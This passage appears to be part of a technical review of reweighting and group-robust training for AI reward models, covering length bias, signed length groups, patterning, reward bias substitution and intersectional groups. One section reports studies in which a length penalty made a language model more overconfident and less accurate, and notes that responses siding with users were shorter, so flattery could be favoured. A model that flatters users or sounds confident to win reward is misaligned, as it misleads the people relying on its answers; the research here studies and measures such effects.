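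All the weights began at 1 and ended between 0.55, for a dataset of easy questions about diagrams, and 1.49, for one that requires reasoning over several steps. Noisy datasets tended to lose weight because training on them did little to improve results on the trusted set. Minimax training would have given them more weight because their loss was high. Cao and colleagues tested the reward model by having it choose the best of eight solutions. On five benchmarks, it was 1.5 to 3.2 points more accurate than a reward model trained with equal weights. Their ablation makes it less certain that the learned weights caused this improvement. Removing them should give something close to the equal-weight model, but that version scored 1.9 points lower than the equal-weight model on one benchmark and 2.3 points higher on another, so other details of training evidently matter about as much.

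In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on ordinary pairwise reward models. They learn a weight for each preference pair rather than for each domain. Partway through a training run, they calculate how a small change in each pair's weight would have affected the loss on a target set, adjust the weights, and continue. They trained on about 155,000 comparisons from a public chat site. The target set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks.

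With equal weights, the loss on new pairs from the target domain was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that scores every response the same. Learned weights reduced it to 0.557. This effect is much larger than the one Jian and Yang found, but the method had the clear advantage of a specified target domain with good labels. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also helped models of up to 7 billion. The method does not protect domains missing from the target set.

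Driss and colleagues also replaced the separate weights with a simple rule that calculates a pair's weight from embeddings of the prompt and both responses. The rule worked about as well and could weight new pairs without further training, so a developer with a good target set may not need to define domains. In another test, they mixed in comparisons that the site had flagged as coming from bots or attackers. The method lowered the weight of these comparisons, which undid the damage in almost all cases. If such comparisons formed their own group, minimax training without a reference loss would probably raise their weight, because their labels are hard to predict.

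Generative reward models average their loss over tokens, so domains with longer critiques get more weight. If critiques average 600 tokens for code and 200 for safety, code gets 75% of the weight even when both domains have the same number of prompts. Su and colleagues correct for this by giving each domain a fixed share of the loss, regardless of critique length. Ordinary reward models don't need this correction because they have one loss per pair.

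### A bias that every domain shares

Domain weights cannot correct a length bias that is equally strong in every domain, as in the example of the reward model whose only input is length.

Subtracting a reference loss does not reveal the bias either. A reference model trained on the same pairs learns the same preference for length, so it makes the same mistakes on pairs where the shorter response won. The excess loss is therefore close to zero in every domain, however strong the bias.

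Selecting data for a domain can even make a length bias worse. Driss and colleagues compared their method with others that keep only the training pairs estimated to be most useful for the target. When these methods kept a small fraction of the data, the selection shifted towards longer responses, and the loss on the target domain rose sharply. The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned to use length as a shortcut. Weighting individual pairs can in principle counteract this by giving more weight, within a domain, to pairs in which the shorter response won, but only if the target labels are less biased towards length.

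A developer can check for a length bias shared across domains by splitting each domain's pairs by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter than the rejected one, then comparing the two mean losses. If the loss is much higher when the chosen response is shorter, and the gap is similar in every domain, changing the domain weights will not fix the bias.

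## Grouping by a suspected bias such as length

If every domain shares a length bias, the groups should be based on length itself. "Bins of length" could mean three different partitions, but only one separates the pairs in which the longer response won from those in which it lost.

### Three kinds of length bin

A developer could group preference pairs by how long the responses are, for instance by their mean length, or by the absolute difference between their lengths. A third option is the signed difference, which is the chosen response's length minus the rejected one's. It is positive for bias-aligned pairs and negative for bias-conflicting ones. The table groups four invented pairs under each rule, with lengths in words.

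| Pair | Chosen | Rejected | Mean length (cut at 500) | Size of difference (cut at 100) | Signed difference (cut at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 150 | 275, short | 250, large | +250, bias-aligned |
| B | 150 | 400 | 275, short | 250, large | −250, bias-conflicting |
| C | 900 | 750 | 825, long | 150, large | +150, bias-aligned |
| D | 40 | 55 | 47.5, short | 15, small | −15, bias-conflicting |

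Pairs A and B have the same two lengths with opposite labels. A reward model that favours long responses gets A right and B wrong, so they belong in different groups. Only the signed difference separates them, because the other two rules ignore the label. Under those rules, swapping the chosen and rejected responses leaves a pair in the same bin, so reweighting the bins may do nothing to weaken the bias.

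Grouping pairs by the size of their length difference can even keep minimax training from correcting a length bias. Suppose a reward model's score is proportional to length, and annotators chose the longer response in 65% of the pairs with a large difference. On pairs with almost no difference, the model gives both responses nearly the same score, so its loss there is about 0.69 however strong the bias is. In the large-difference bin, the loss stays below 0.69 as long as the longer response leads by less than about 1.28 points, although the lead that best fits these data is 0.62. Minimax training minimizes only the highest bin loss, so it would not correct a length preference up to about twice as strong as the one the annotators showed.

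Bins of absolute length are still useful for diagnosis. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025; not the Zhao behind PAFO) sorted responses into bins 25 tokens wide, plotted the mean reward in each, and fitted a curve of reward against length. Reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. A curve like this shows where the bias is strongest, which helps in deciding how large a length difference must be to count.

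### Near-ties and thresholds

With the cut at zero, a pair whose responses differ by two words counts as fully bias-aligned or bias-conflicting. Its group may depend on whether the developer counts words, characters or tokens. Such near-ties make the groups look more alike, though the group weights still work. The earlier reward model that used both quality and length had a loss of 0.33 on bias-aligned pairs and 0.73 on bias-conflicting pairs. If near-ties with a loss of 0.50 made up 30% of each group, the gap would shrink from 0.40 to 0.28, and the weights would move more slowly.

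Giving near-ties their own group can make the reward model worse. Responses of nearly equal length may also be close in quality, which makes the choice between them noisier. Suppose annotators choose the worse response in 29% of near-ties, against 20% elsewhere. The near-tie group then has an irreducible loss of 0.60. Minimax training lowers the points for quality from 1.39 to 0.90 to fit this group. Reducing the length weight below about 0.2 would not lower the worst-group loss, because the bias-conflicting loss is already under 0.60. The model ends up less sensitive to quality and still somewhat biased. It is safer to leave near-ties in the two signed groups and assign exact ties at random.

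Exact ties in length may also point to a fault in the data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, found 2,504 pairs with identical responses among the 77,012 in Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public preference dataset. Their software had truncated these pairs before the end of the prompt, leaving nothing of either response. A developer should measure length after truncation and drop pairs that have no response text left.

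A threshold can be a ratio instead of a fixed number of words. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) counted one response as longer only if it was at least 1.3 times the length of the other. By that standard, pair C is a near-tie (900 words is 1.2 times 750) and pair D is not (55 is nearly 1.4 times 40). A threshold of 100 words classifies both pairs the opposite way. The curve that Zhao and colleagues found supports using a ratio, since a few extra words changed the reward more in short responses than in long ones.

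Liu and colleagues used the threshold for a test set, so they could discard every pair below it. A training partition has to account for those pairs. One option is to exclude them from the worst-group comparison and count them only in an average-loss term.

### How reward models perform on the two groups

Wang and colleagues, citing Singhal and colleagues (2024), report that annotators chose the longer response in 56 to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on these data learn a strong correlation between length and reward from this mild imbalance. Weighting each bias-conflicting pair only 1.3 to 1.7 times as heavily as each bias-aligned pair would balance the two signed groups. Neither group is small, and a word count is enough to assign each pair to its group.

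Zhao and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two groups. They trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of conversations and tested them on 5,000 others. In 58% of the test pairs, the chosen response was the longer one. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts from an ordinary reward model and fits a small network that predicts the reward from length alone. It then continues training the reward model on the preference pairs, with a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps.

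| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
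| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

(The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per unit of length. ODIN trains one output for quality and another for length, then discards the second.)

The ordinary Gemma model did worse than chance when the rejected response was longer, although its overall accuracy was 66.4%. FiMi-RM nearly closed the gap between these pairs and those with a longer chosen response. Its overall accuracy barely dropped, but its accuracy on the pairs with a longer chosen response fell by 7 to 12 points. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is no real loss, since a model that always preferred the longer response would get all of those pairs right. Their tests of the finished scores support this. When each reward model picked the best of eight responses, FiMi-RM's picks were 15% shorter for Qwen and 29% shorter for Gemma, and their win rate was about four percentage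 points higher after adjusting for length.

Comparing accuracy on the two groups can also fail to reveal a bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports accuracy on both groups in RewardBench for length and four other features, such as exclamation marks and bold text. GRM, a two-billion-parameter reward model, was right on 89.9% of pairs with a longer preferred response and 89.3% of pairs with a shorter one, so it appeared to have no length bias.

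The same model, GRM, showed a large gap on RM-Bench. This test set has a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Every style occurs equally often with correct and incorrect answers. GRM scored 86.7% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style (the Easy split) and 45.7% when it had the plainer one (the Hard split). The RewardBench pairs were probably easy enough that quality outweighed style, so a small gap on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that a reward model is unbiased.

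Liu and colleagues built a harder test from a public set of 140,000 human comparisons. They took English, single-turn pairs without code in which one response was at least 1.3 times longer and had at least as much Markdown. They kept 1,000 pairs in which the person had chosen the shorter response. Five reward models averaged 32.8% accuracy on these pairs, and one scored 20.3%.

BiasReducer changes only the final linear layer. It learns which directions in the model's internal representation correspond to attributes such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, then reduces the layer's reliance on those that most affect the scores in a new dataset. Average accuracy on the style-conflict test rose to 50.8%, compared with 37.6% for further training on augmented preference pairs. The gain is large but only brings the models up to chance. Every pair in the test is bias-conflicting, so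 a model that always picked the shorter, plainer response would score 100%. The test needs a matching set of bias-aligned pairs to detect overcorrection.

These studies use signed length groups only to evaluate reward models. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues train a reward model with minimax over such groups. The case for doing so rests on the success of similar groups with ordinary classifiers and on the worked examples with a length-only model. FiMi-RM also shows that a reward model can reach nearly equal accuracy on both groups without losing much overall accuracy, though it uses a different method.

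### Reweighting individual pairs

Wang and colleagues come closest to reweighting by length, but they give each preference pair its own weight. Their method, called patterning, starts from a trained reward model and samples many slightly altered copies of it. If a training pair's loss and the loss on a benchmark tend to rise and fall together across the copies, then giving that pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The strength of this relation is the pair's susceptibility. The developer specifies how each benchmark loss should change, and the method solves for the smallest set of adjustments $s_j$ expected to bring that about. Pair $j$ gets the weight

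$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\, s_j$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. A new reward model then trains on the weighted pairs. If a weight is negative, the method swaps the chosen and rejected responses and uses the weight's absolute value.

The simplest target was a higher loss on RM-Bench's Easy split and a lower loss on its Normal split, where both answers have the same style, and on its Hard split. A finer target was a higher Easy loss and a lower Hard loss in each of five domains, with the Normal loss unchanged. The reward models were based on Gemma 2 9B, and the table gives their accuracy. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

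| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |
| Weights from length alone | 46.3 | 66.7 | 72.0 | 64.6 |

(The last row comes from a single run, in which the ordinary model scored 74.0 on RewardBench 2. The others are averages of five runs.)

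The last row is weaker evidence against length groups than it looks, because its weights went much further than minimax training could. Wang and colleagues set the weights by the signed length difference alone, and the reward model ended up strongly preferring the plainer answer. By their formula, the weight reaches zero when the chosen response's length advantage is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Beyond that it turns negative, so the model trains on reversed labels, with a weight of 1.5 at one standard deviation. Group weights are never negative, and minimax training stops shifting weight once the two groups' losses are equal. Wang and colleagues also note that they did not tune the strength of these length-only weights.

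Length explained little of the variation in patterning's weights. With the three-part target, the correlation between a pair's weight and its signed length difference was −0.23, so length accounted for only about 5% of the variation. With the fifteen-part target, the correlation was almost zero. Pairs with the same length difference often received very different weights, and a partition into two length groups cannot weight such pairs differently.

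Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, whereas minimax training adds very little computation to an ordinary run. The developer also needs a benchmark that already separates style from quality. Here, the same benchmark set the target and measured the result, so the gain on the Hard split may overstate how well the method works elsewhere. The weights can be reused, however. Those computed for the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points on a larger one, but by only 2.8 points on a Llama model.

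### When the longer response is better

Patterning with the three-part target also caused a serious failure on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. RM-Bench includes such questions and treats a full answer as right and a refusal as wrong. On the Easy version, where the full answer was also more elaborate than the refusal, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

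Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and the method had reversed the labels on 27% of them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 without losing any of the gain on the Hard split. The method had treated the length difference as bias, even though a full answer is longer than a refusal for a good reason. Minimax training over signed length groups would put all 2,112 pairs in the bias-aligned group and reduce their weight along with the rest of that group.

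The problem also occurs outside refusals. Suppose annotators have no length preference and choose the better response 80% of the time. If the better response is the longer one in 65% of pairs, because thorough answers take space, the annotators choose the longer response in 59% of pairs ($0.8 \times 0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.35$), well within the range for open datasets. Suppose a reward model trained on their choices gives $v$ points for quality and $w$ points for length.

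| Training objective | $v$ | $w$ | Bias-aligned loss | Bias-conflicting loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Worst of the two groups | 1.39 | −0.41 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Average training produces an unbiased model here, but minimax training introduces a bias towards short responses because the groups depend on the label. When annotators mistakenly choose the worse response, it is usually the shorter one, so mistakes make up 32% of the bias-conflicting group and 12% of the other. An unbiased model therefore has a higher loss on bias-conflicting pairs, and minimax training corrects for a bias the model doesn't have. Minimax training removed the bias exactly in the earlier example only because quality and length were independent.

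A developer cannot tell whether a reward model has a length bias just from finding that annotators chose the longer response 59% of the time and that the loss is higher on pairs where they chose the shorter one.

Some prompts also call for long responses. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring the legitimate influence of length. They instead adapt the correction to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same issue with FiMi-RM, since people often value detail and sometimes ask for it explicitly.

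Suppose half the prompts ask for detail, and annotators choose the longer response 80% of the time on these and 50% of the time on the rest. A reward model given the prompt and the response lengths should learn a length weight of 1.39 for prompts that ask for detail and 0 for the others. Minimax training over signed length groups gives 0.77 and −0.62 instead. This weakens the justified preference for longer responses on the detail prompts and adds an unjustified preference for shorter ones on the rest, where the model predicts that the longer response will win only 35% of the time.

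A stricter definition of bias makes the conflict worse. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) train a reward model only on factors that are statistically independent of a chosen stand-in for the bias, such as length. By that rule, thoroughness would count as part of the bias whenever thorough responses tend to be longer.

A developer can guard against overcorrection by measuring how style affects the model's accuracy. Pairs like those in RM-Bench vary style independently of quality, so an unbiased model should do about equally well on the Easy and Hard splits. If Hard accuracy rises above Easy accuracy, the correction has gone too far. A developer could mix the average loss with the worst-group loss, as Ramesh and colleagues proposed, and increase the weight on the worst-group loss only until the gap between the splits closes.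 Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate training pairs that separate content from verbosity, which corrects the data itself instead of reweighting pairs that mix the two.

Subtracting a reference loss can also work if the reference model does not share the bias. In the example with unbiased annotators, the correct reference losses are 0.39 and 0.66, and minimax training leaves $w$ at 0 when they are subtracted. A reference model trained on pairs rewritten to have matching lengths might come close to these values.

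Some pairs have an obvious reason for their length difference, such as a refusal or a request for detail. The developer can keep these out of the length groups and train on them with ordinary weights. Wang and colleagues' experiment with resetting the weights on refusals suggests that this can prevent much of the damage.

### When another bias takes its place

Even if the correction for length is the right size, the reward model may come to rely on something else. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this "reward bias substitution" in their paper of the same name: suppressing one unwanted feature shifts optimization pressure onto others correlated with it.

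They demonstrated it by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against an existing reward model. Before each update, they subtracted a penalty proportional to the response's length. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs of each. The following changed between no penalty and the strongest penalty:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
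| Mean response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Mean confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

With the length penalty, responses became shorter as intended, but the language model also became more confident and much less accurate. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Reinforcement learning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism: a length penalty discourages qualifications because they take up space, and reward models tend to favour responses that sound confident.

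Eight language models gave 14,375 responses to people who described personal conflicts and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore also favour flattery, although in the main experiment Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in how often the model gave in to a user's pressure.

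Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed test distribution, such as a standard benchmark score, can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. Their proof compares four cases that differ only in the language model the developer starts from. The reward model, correction, true quality and test data are the same, so each benchmark score is the same in all four. After optimization, however, one case is a clean success, one improves quality while shifting another bias, one is a harmful substitution and one is an overcorrection.

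This is possible because the finished language model depends on the starting model as well as on the reward. A reward model that overrates overconfident responses may do little damage if the starting model rarely writes them, but optimization has many more of them to reinforce if the starting model writes them often. The test data don't show how often the starting model writes such responses, however many examples there are.

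An existing length correction shows the same gap between tests and outcomes. It estimates how reward varies with length by local regression and subtracts the estimate. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled over all prompts, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter responses, and three of these did so more strongly than they had correlated with length before the correction. When Shinoda and colleagues tested the same correction, RewardBench alone would have suggested a clear improvement, with one reward model's overall accuracy rising from 86.7% to 90.1%. On RM-Bench, however, that model's Hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% while its Easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%.

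Lamparth and colleagues studied penalties and other edits to the reward, not minimax training, so extending their findings to length groups is an inference. The inference is reasonable because giving bias-conflicting pairs more weight also gives more weight to any other trait their chosen responses share. Suppose the chosen response is the more confident one in 50% of bias-aligned pairs and 70% of bias-conflicting pairs. If 60% of pairs are bias-aligned, annotators chose the more confident response 58% of the time overall. Weighting the two groups equally raises that share to 60%, and in a reward model whose only feature was confidence, the weight on confidence would rise from 0.32 to 0.41.

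The effect in this example is modest, and minimax training can be expected to cause less substitution than a length penalty. A penalty deducts as many points for a useful sentence as for padding of the same length. Minimax training still learns from human choices, so it can replace length with signs of quality if the pairs contain them, but whether it does so in practice is unknown.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that an evaluator can tell the different outcomes apart by also examining the responses that a language model produces after optimization, with and without the correction. The evaluator needs to measure both true quality and the other unwanted features. They recommend running best-of-N selection or a short round of reinforcement learning with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published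 corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

An easier first check for a reward model trained on length groups is to split held-out pairs by the sign of other features, as Shinoda and colleagues did with exclamation marks and bold text. A gap that widens after training is a warning, but the theorem means that an unchanged gap doesn't rule out a problem. If the model does start relying on confidence instead of length, the developer can add confidence to the partition, though this creates more and smaller groups.

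## Finer groups and intersectional groups

Adding confidence to a partition based on length turns two groups into four, and adding another feature would make eight. Splitting groups can only strengthen the guarantee from a low worst-group loss, but whether it improves the reward model depends on where the groups are split.

### A bound on the parts is a bound on the whole

Split a group $G$ into parts, and let $s_h$ be the share of its pairs in part $h$. The group's mean loss is a weighted mean of its parts' losses, and a weighted mean cannot exceed its largest term:

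$$L_G = \sum_h s_h L_h \;\le\; \max_h L_h$$

If every part has a loss below 0.5, so does the whole group, but a group with a loss below 0.5 can still contain a part with a higher one. Because a loss is never negative, a part with a share $s_h$ of the group's pairs has a loss $L_h$ of at most $L_G / s_h$, where $L_G$ is the group's loss. If the group's loss is 0.30, a part with half the pairs could have a loss of 0.60, and a part with 5% of them could have a loss of 6.

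A coarse group's data distribution is a weighted average of its parts' distributions, $P_G = \sum_h s_h P_h$, where $s_h$ is part $h$'s share of group $G$. Giving each part the weight $q_G s_h$ therefore reproduces any mixture that weights $q_G$ on the coarse groups can make, so refinement can enlarge the uncertainty set but never shrink it. As a result, the lowest achievable worst-group loss stays the same or rises.

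### One pair per group

Taken to its limit, refinement puts every pair in its own group. Minimax training then lowers the largest loss on any single pair, which is often a pair with the wrong label. Take 1,000 pairs in which one response is obviously better, and suppose an annotator clicked the wrong one once. The reward model gives the better response $v$ extra points. Average training sets $v = \log 999$, or about 6.9. With one pair per group, any positive $v$ pushes the loss on the mislabelled pair above 0.69, and any negative $v$ does the same to the other 999. The best compromise is $v = 0$, so one slip cancels everything the other pairs could teach. (A larger model would memorize the bad label instead.)

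Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe the same limit for fairness in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, so it makes no sense to demand fairness for every conceivable group. They compare this demand to overfitting and ask for fairness only across large groups that a reasonably simple rule can define.

The problem starts well before the limit. In the earlier example of the safety domain, annotators split evenly on 60% of the pairs and agree on the rest, which gives an irreducible loss of 0.42. If a finer partition separates the contested pairs from the others, the contested part has an irreducible loss of 0.69 and the other part has none. The worst-group loss then can't fall below 0.69, and the weight shifts to pairs from which the model can't learn anything. When a group is split, some part always has an irreducible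 loss at least as high as the whole group's, so subtracting a reference loss becomes more important as the groups get finer. Each part also needs its own reference loss.

### Splitting along the line of the failure

A split helps only if the failure is more common in one part than in the other. In the earlier spyware example, 20 requests with a loss of 2.5 left the mean loss of 1,000 code pairs at only 0.295. If the developer splits the code pairs by programming language and the spyware requests are spread evenly, both new groups also have a mean loss of 0.295, and the failure stays just as hidden. Splitting by whether the prompt asks for something harmful gives groups with mean losses of 2.5 and 0.25, so training can put more weight on the spyware requests.

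Alloula and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers show how much this matters, because they include several ways of getting from four groups to eight. As before, $Y$ is the label, $A$ is the shortcut and $S$ is the second attribute. The table gives the average accuracy for the value of $S$ on which the classifier does worse.

| Four groups based on | Split by | Accuracy with four groups | Accuracy with eight groups |
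|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ and $Y$ | Chance | 0.699 | 0.700 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | Chance | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| $S$ and $Y$ | $A$ | 0.699 | 0.792 |
| $A$ and $Y$ | $S$ | 0.779 | 0.792 |

Random splits did not make the useless groups useful or the useful ones worse. Splitting the useless groups by the shortcut attribute raised accuracy by nine points. The gain in the last row is small compared with the variation between runs.

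Random halves are an artificial test, so Alloula and colleagues also divided the online comments by real categories at two levels of detail. For gender, the coarser partition recorded whether a comment mentioned gender, and the finer one distinguished mentions of men from mentions of other genders. For religion, the coarser partition recorded any mention of religion, and the finer one recorded mentions of Christianity in particular. The level of detail made no significant difference to either group DRO or resampling.

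Alloula and colleagues conclude that finer groups are unlikely to do harm and may help a developer who doesn't know which attribute is responsible. That is reasonable for a handful of groups, but the experiments don't support extending it to hundreds. The case for dividing broad categories is stronger when the goal is to measure performance. They cite a study of clinical risk models by Movva and colleagues, which found that performance often varied more within the four usual ethnic categories than between them.

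Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, compared more finely graded partitions while fine-tuning a language model. The model reads messages between patients and clinicians and labels the function of each passage, such as giving information or sharing a decision, so the task does not involve preferences. The labels consist of nine broad codes and 38 sub-codes. Their version of group DRO smooths each group's loss over time and gives extra weight only to groups that stay difficult, leaving the others at their normal weight. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for Llama-3.2-3B.

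| Groups used in training | Codes | Sub-codes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 78.85 | 64.90 |
| Code | 79.98 | 66.03 |
| Sub-code | 79.14 | 66.12 |
| Number of labels in the example | 79.21 | 65.53 |
| Code and sub-code | 79.20 | 65.43 |
| Code, sub-code and number of labels | 78.82 | 65.38 |

The nine broad groups did best on codes. The finest partition lost all the improvement on codes and more than half the improvement on sub-codes. This is unsurprising because the rarest sub-code appears only twice, and dividing it further leaves almost no data to learn from. Fodeh and colleagues interpret the narrow spread of results as a sign that their method is robust to the choice of groups.

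The comparison of partitions is limited evidence about group DRO in general. The scores are averages over the test set, so a fine partition might have protected a rare group without this appearing in the table. The method also limits the weights, which may be why a poor partition did so little damage. Standard group DRO scored 76.74 on codes with this model, below ordinary fine-tuning, but the comparison did not include it.

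### When both attributes look fair

Crossing two attributes gives a partition that refines both of them, so a bound that holds for every combination of age and domain also holds for every age group and every domain. But a bound on age groups and domains separately can fail badly for some combinations. In this invented example, each of the four cells holds a quarter of the pairs, and the entries are a reward model's accuracy in per cent.

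| | Safety prompts | Code prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older annotators | 95 | 55 | 75 |
| Younger annotators | 55 | 95 | 75 |
| All annotators | 75 | 75 | 75 |

A developer who checks accuracy by age or by domain finds 75% in every group, yet the model does little better than chance on half the data. That half comes from two of the four cells formed by combining age and domain. Reweighting by age can't help, because the two weak cells make up half of each age group's pairs, and therefore half the total under any age weights. The same is true of reweighting by domain. Weighting the four cells separately can raise the weak cells' share to anything up to 100%.

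Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, a classifier approves every black man and every white woman, and nobody else. It approves half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair on either attribute alone. They report that standard training on real data can produce similar violations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, adds that common remedies, including reweighting, often satisfy the constraints on single attributes but leave substantial violations at the intersections.

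*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known study by Buolamwini and Gebru of commercial image classifiers, in which the gaps for combinations of gender and skin tone were larger than the sum of the separate gaps. All of this evidence comes from classifiers. A reward model is unlikely to show the perfect cancellation in the table, but partial cancellation is enough to make a bad cell look tolerable.

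### Too many cells to list

Crossing every attribute quickly becomes impractical. Five attributes with four values each make $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells, and a sixth makes 4,096. Split across 1,024 cells, the 77,012 pairs in Skywork-Reward-Preference would average 75 per cell, but many cells would be empty. The loss is also unreliable in cells with only a few pairs.

One alternative is to search for the worst group without listing every group. Kearns and colleagues framed this as a game between a learner, which trains a classifier, and an auditor, which looks for the group that the current classifier treats most unfairly. The learner must then account for that group. They proved that the auditor's task is as hard as a standard learning problem, so no fast method is likely to succeed every time, but ordinary learning methods can often find the worst group. On a dataset about communities and crime,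 the game approximately equalized false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule on 18 attributes can define.

Němeček and colleagues restrict the search to plain combinations, such as women over 60, and use an exact optimization method that is guaranteed to find the worst one if it runs to completion. During training, they add a fairness constraint for a combination only after the search finds that the current classifier violates it, and fewer than ten constraints were often enough.

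Both searches measure a violation by multiplying a group's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 50 percentage points in a group with 1% of the population therefore counts the same as a one-point gap in a group with half the population. This weighting keeps tiny groups from dominating the search, but it also allows serious failures in them.

A simpler option is to fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the reward model's loss on held-out pairs from their tags. Each path through the tree describes a combination of tags, and the combinations with the highest predicted loss are candidates for new groups. If a combination also has high loss on pairs that were not used to fit the tree, it is worth adding to the partition.

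### Crossing domain with signed length

The most promising crossings for a reward model may not involve demographics. Suppose two domains are the same size, and annotators chose the longer response in 70% of the pairs in domain 1 and 30% of the pairs in domain 2. The reward model's only inputs are response length and domain, so training on the average loss gives it a length weight of 0.85 in domain 1 and −0.85 in domain 2. Its mean losses are as follows.

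| | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Domain 2 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Both domains | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

This is the two-by-two problem again, caused here by the model's two length biases, which run in opposite directions. They cancel when the developer groups pairs by signed length, and grouping by domain hides each of them. Minimax training with either partition gives the same weights as average training. With the four crossed groups, it sets both length weights to zero, because any other value raises the loss on one of the groups above 0.69.

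RLHF-V and POVID, two of the image-and-text datasets described earlier, come close to these figures. If a reward model learned a different length bias for each dataset, signed length groups over the combined data would show a much smaller gap than actually exists.

Crossing domain with signed length is also easy. Ten domains make 20 groups, and a word count is enough to split each domain. If annotators choose the longer response about 60% of the time in a domain, the smaller group still has about 40% of the domain's pairs. Crossing five demographic attributes produces far smaller groups. Unless there is a specific reason to expect the demographic groups to differ, it probably also helps less, because demographics predict few choices on most prompts.

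The closest evidence from reward models comes from the patterning experiments by Wang and colleagues. Setting separate goals for five domains reduced the gain on plainer correct answers but more than halved the loss on elaborate ones. The finer target also included a goal of no change on pairs with matching styles, so the split into domains may not explain all of the improvement.

A developer can cross only some domains with length. For example, if longer answers to medical questions are better, the developer can leave medical advice as one group and split by length only the domains where extra length is mostly padding.

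### Letting groups overlap

A developer can make each attribute value its own group instead of crossing the attributes. Five attributes with four values each then give 20 groups instead of 1,024, and every pair belongs to five of them. The groups overlap, so they no longer form a partition, but the worst-group loss is still the highest mean loss among the 20 groups. The training step described earlier multiplies a pair's gradient by the sum of $\frac{N}{N_g} q_g$ over all the groups that contain the pair.

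Low losses on all 20 groups guarantee good average performance for every single attribute value, such as older annotators or safety prompts, but guarantee little about older annotators judging safety prompts. In the two-by-two example, all four overlapping groups are at 75%, and reweighting them doesn't change the share of pairs from the weak cells. Every overlapping group is a mixture of the crossed cells, so the uncertainty set is never larger than the one for the full crossing.

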